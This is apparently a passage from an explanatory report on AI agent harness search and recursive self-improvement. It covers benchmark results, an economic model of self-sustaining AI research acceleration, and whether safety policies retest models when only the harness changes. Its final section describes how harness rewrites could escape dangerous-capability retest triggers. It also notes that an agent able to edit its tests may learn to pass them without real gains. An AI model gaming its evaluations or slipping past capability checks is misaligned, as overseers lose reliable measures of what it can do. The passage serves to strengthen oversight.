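| Pi | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Edit and test in one step | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| Shorten the conversation at cheaper moments | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Compress build logs | 44.6 | 43.4 |
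| Replace long outputs with excerpts | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| All four changes | 42.0 | 42.2 |

With Opus 5, three of the changes each raised the score by 2.3 to 5.7 points when used alone, but all the changes together lowered it by 2.5 points. Some of these differences may be noise, but the pattern is still a problem for any forecast that multiplies the gain from one improvement by the number of improvements a search might find.

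The full design did cut costs by about a third, and savings, unlike scores, can compound. If the same saving applied to the search itself, a fixed budget would pay for about one and a half times as many runs in the next cycle. If every cycle cut costs by another third, the number of affordable runs would keep growing by half, which looks like compounding, while the dollars saved per run would shrink, which looks like diminishing returns.

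Repeated savings might also reduce ability, because the search accepts small losses in performance. On EdgeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 93.7% of its score with the full design. Five successive losses of that size would leave about 72% of the original score. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the design solved 15 and Pi solved 18, but the design cost about a quarter less.

One small experiment, with one run per setup, tested the design on work closer to AI research. Twenty agents, directed by a coordinating agent that collected their results, had two hours to speed up a kernel, a low-level program of the kind that AI systems use for heavy calculation. With the new harness, they reduced the running time to 1,127 simulated machine cycles for $60. With Pi, they reached 1,366 cycles for $82. The new harness therefore made the group more effective, but the group was expensive compared with a single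 Codex agent, which reached 1,333 cycles for $39.

*SoL-Pi* measures only the first gain. The researchers plan to start their next search from the new harness, but until they do, there is no second gain to compare with the first. They describe compounding as a long-term vision that their study has not demonstrated.

### The route through training

A better research agent can also work on the training of the next model. This route is slower and more expensive because each cycle includes a training run, but it can raise the limit that a frozen model imposes. The two routes can be combined, since developers can train a model on runs from a searched design. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by updating the weights, the harness and the solutions to a task together. Luo and colleagues point out that methods that edit only the harness remain limited by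 the tasks and the evaluator around them.

Changing the weights also causes problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model got worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulated. A harness edit that causes a problem is much easier to undo than a weight update.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback through AI research is at present. They ask whether progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three effects:

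(progress per unit of research effort) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

For the first effect, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level) by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, which gives a value of 1. For the third effect, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

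The second effect is the hardest to measure. For the product to exceed 1, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That makes the product, which plays much the same part as r in the illustration, about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that it is getting stronger.

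The conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If we use that figure in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

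The 9% covers every way in which AI helps AI research, and design search is only a small part of that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model. Harness design fits that description, so it is a likely source of early gains and of what they call a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when another part of the system becomes the limit. If two steps each use half of the computing power, even cutting one to zero would only double overall efficiency.

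Tests of AI agents on training research fit this account so far. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and several researchers they cite have observed that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder describes a test in which METR gave six models a program for training a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The agents could spend up to $10,000, which would pay for a speedup of about 4% at the human rate, but they made only small contributions.

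### When should developers test a model again?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that monitoring AI systems and shaping their behaviour will matter more if they come to build their own successors. Developers already test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined when the published safety policies call for a new test. Google DeepMind's policy calls for one at the end of a post-training run. Anthropic's calls for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. A team that rewrites only the harness may not meet the post-training or compute condition, even if the system becomes much more capable.

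The developers do use good harnesses in these tests, so the gap concerns harnesses that someone builds afterwards. In six months, a team could run about ninety ten-round searches, one after another, at the speed Yu and colleagues reported. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points, which shows how much a harness can change the measured ability of a fixed model, although the better harness mostly used features that the developer already offered.

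One objection is that most searches gain far less than that. The best proposer on OfficeQA finished about two points ahead of a free coding agent, and the equal-budget searches on Terminal-Bench gained nothing on new tasks. If typical gains are this small, a developer can allow for them with a safety margin when it first tests the model. Frequent retests would then cost money and find little.

A safety margin works only if the developer can predict how much a later harness will add to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's policy treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic's acknowledges that the science is not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Poor transfer is only partly reassuring, because a design that helps with one kind of cyberattack can be dangerous even if it is useless for everything else, provided that it works on real targets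 and not only on the benchmark.

OpenAI's policy also covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, which could include a new harness, but someone has to decide whether the advance is substantial. A more specific rule could use the measurement from the proposed harness experiment. The developer would keep a private set of hazardous tasks that the model failed over many attempts during its first evaluation. It would rerun them whenever an agent had written and kept new tools, and repeat the full evaluation if the agent now solved some of the tasks. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, because it may then learn to pass them without getting better at the tasks.
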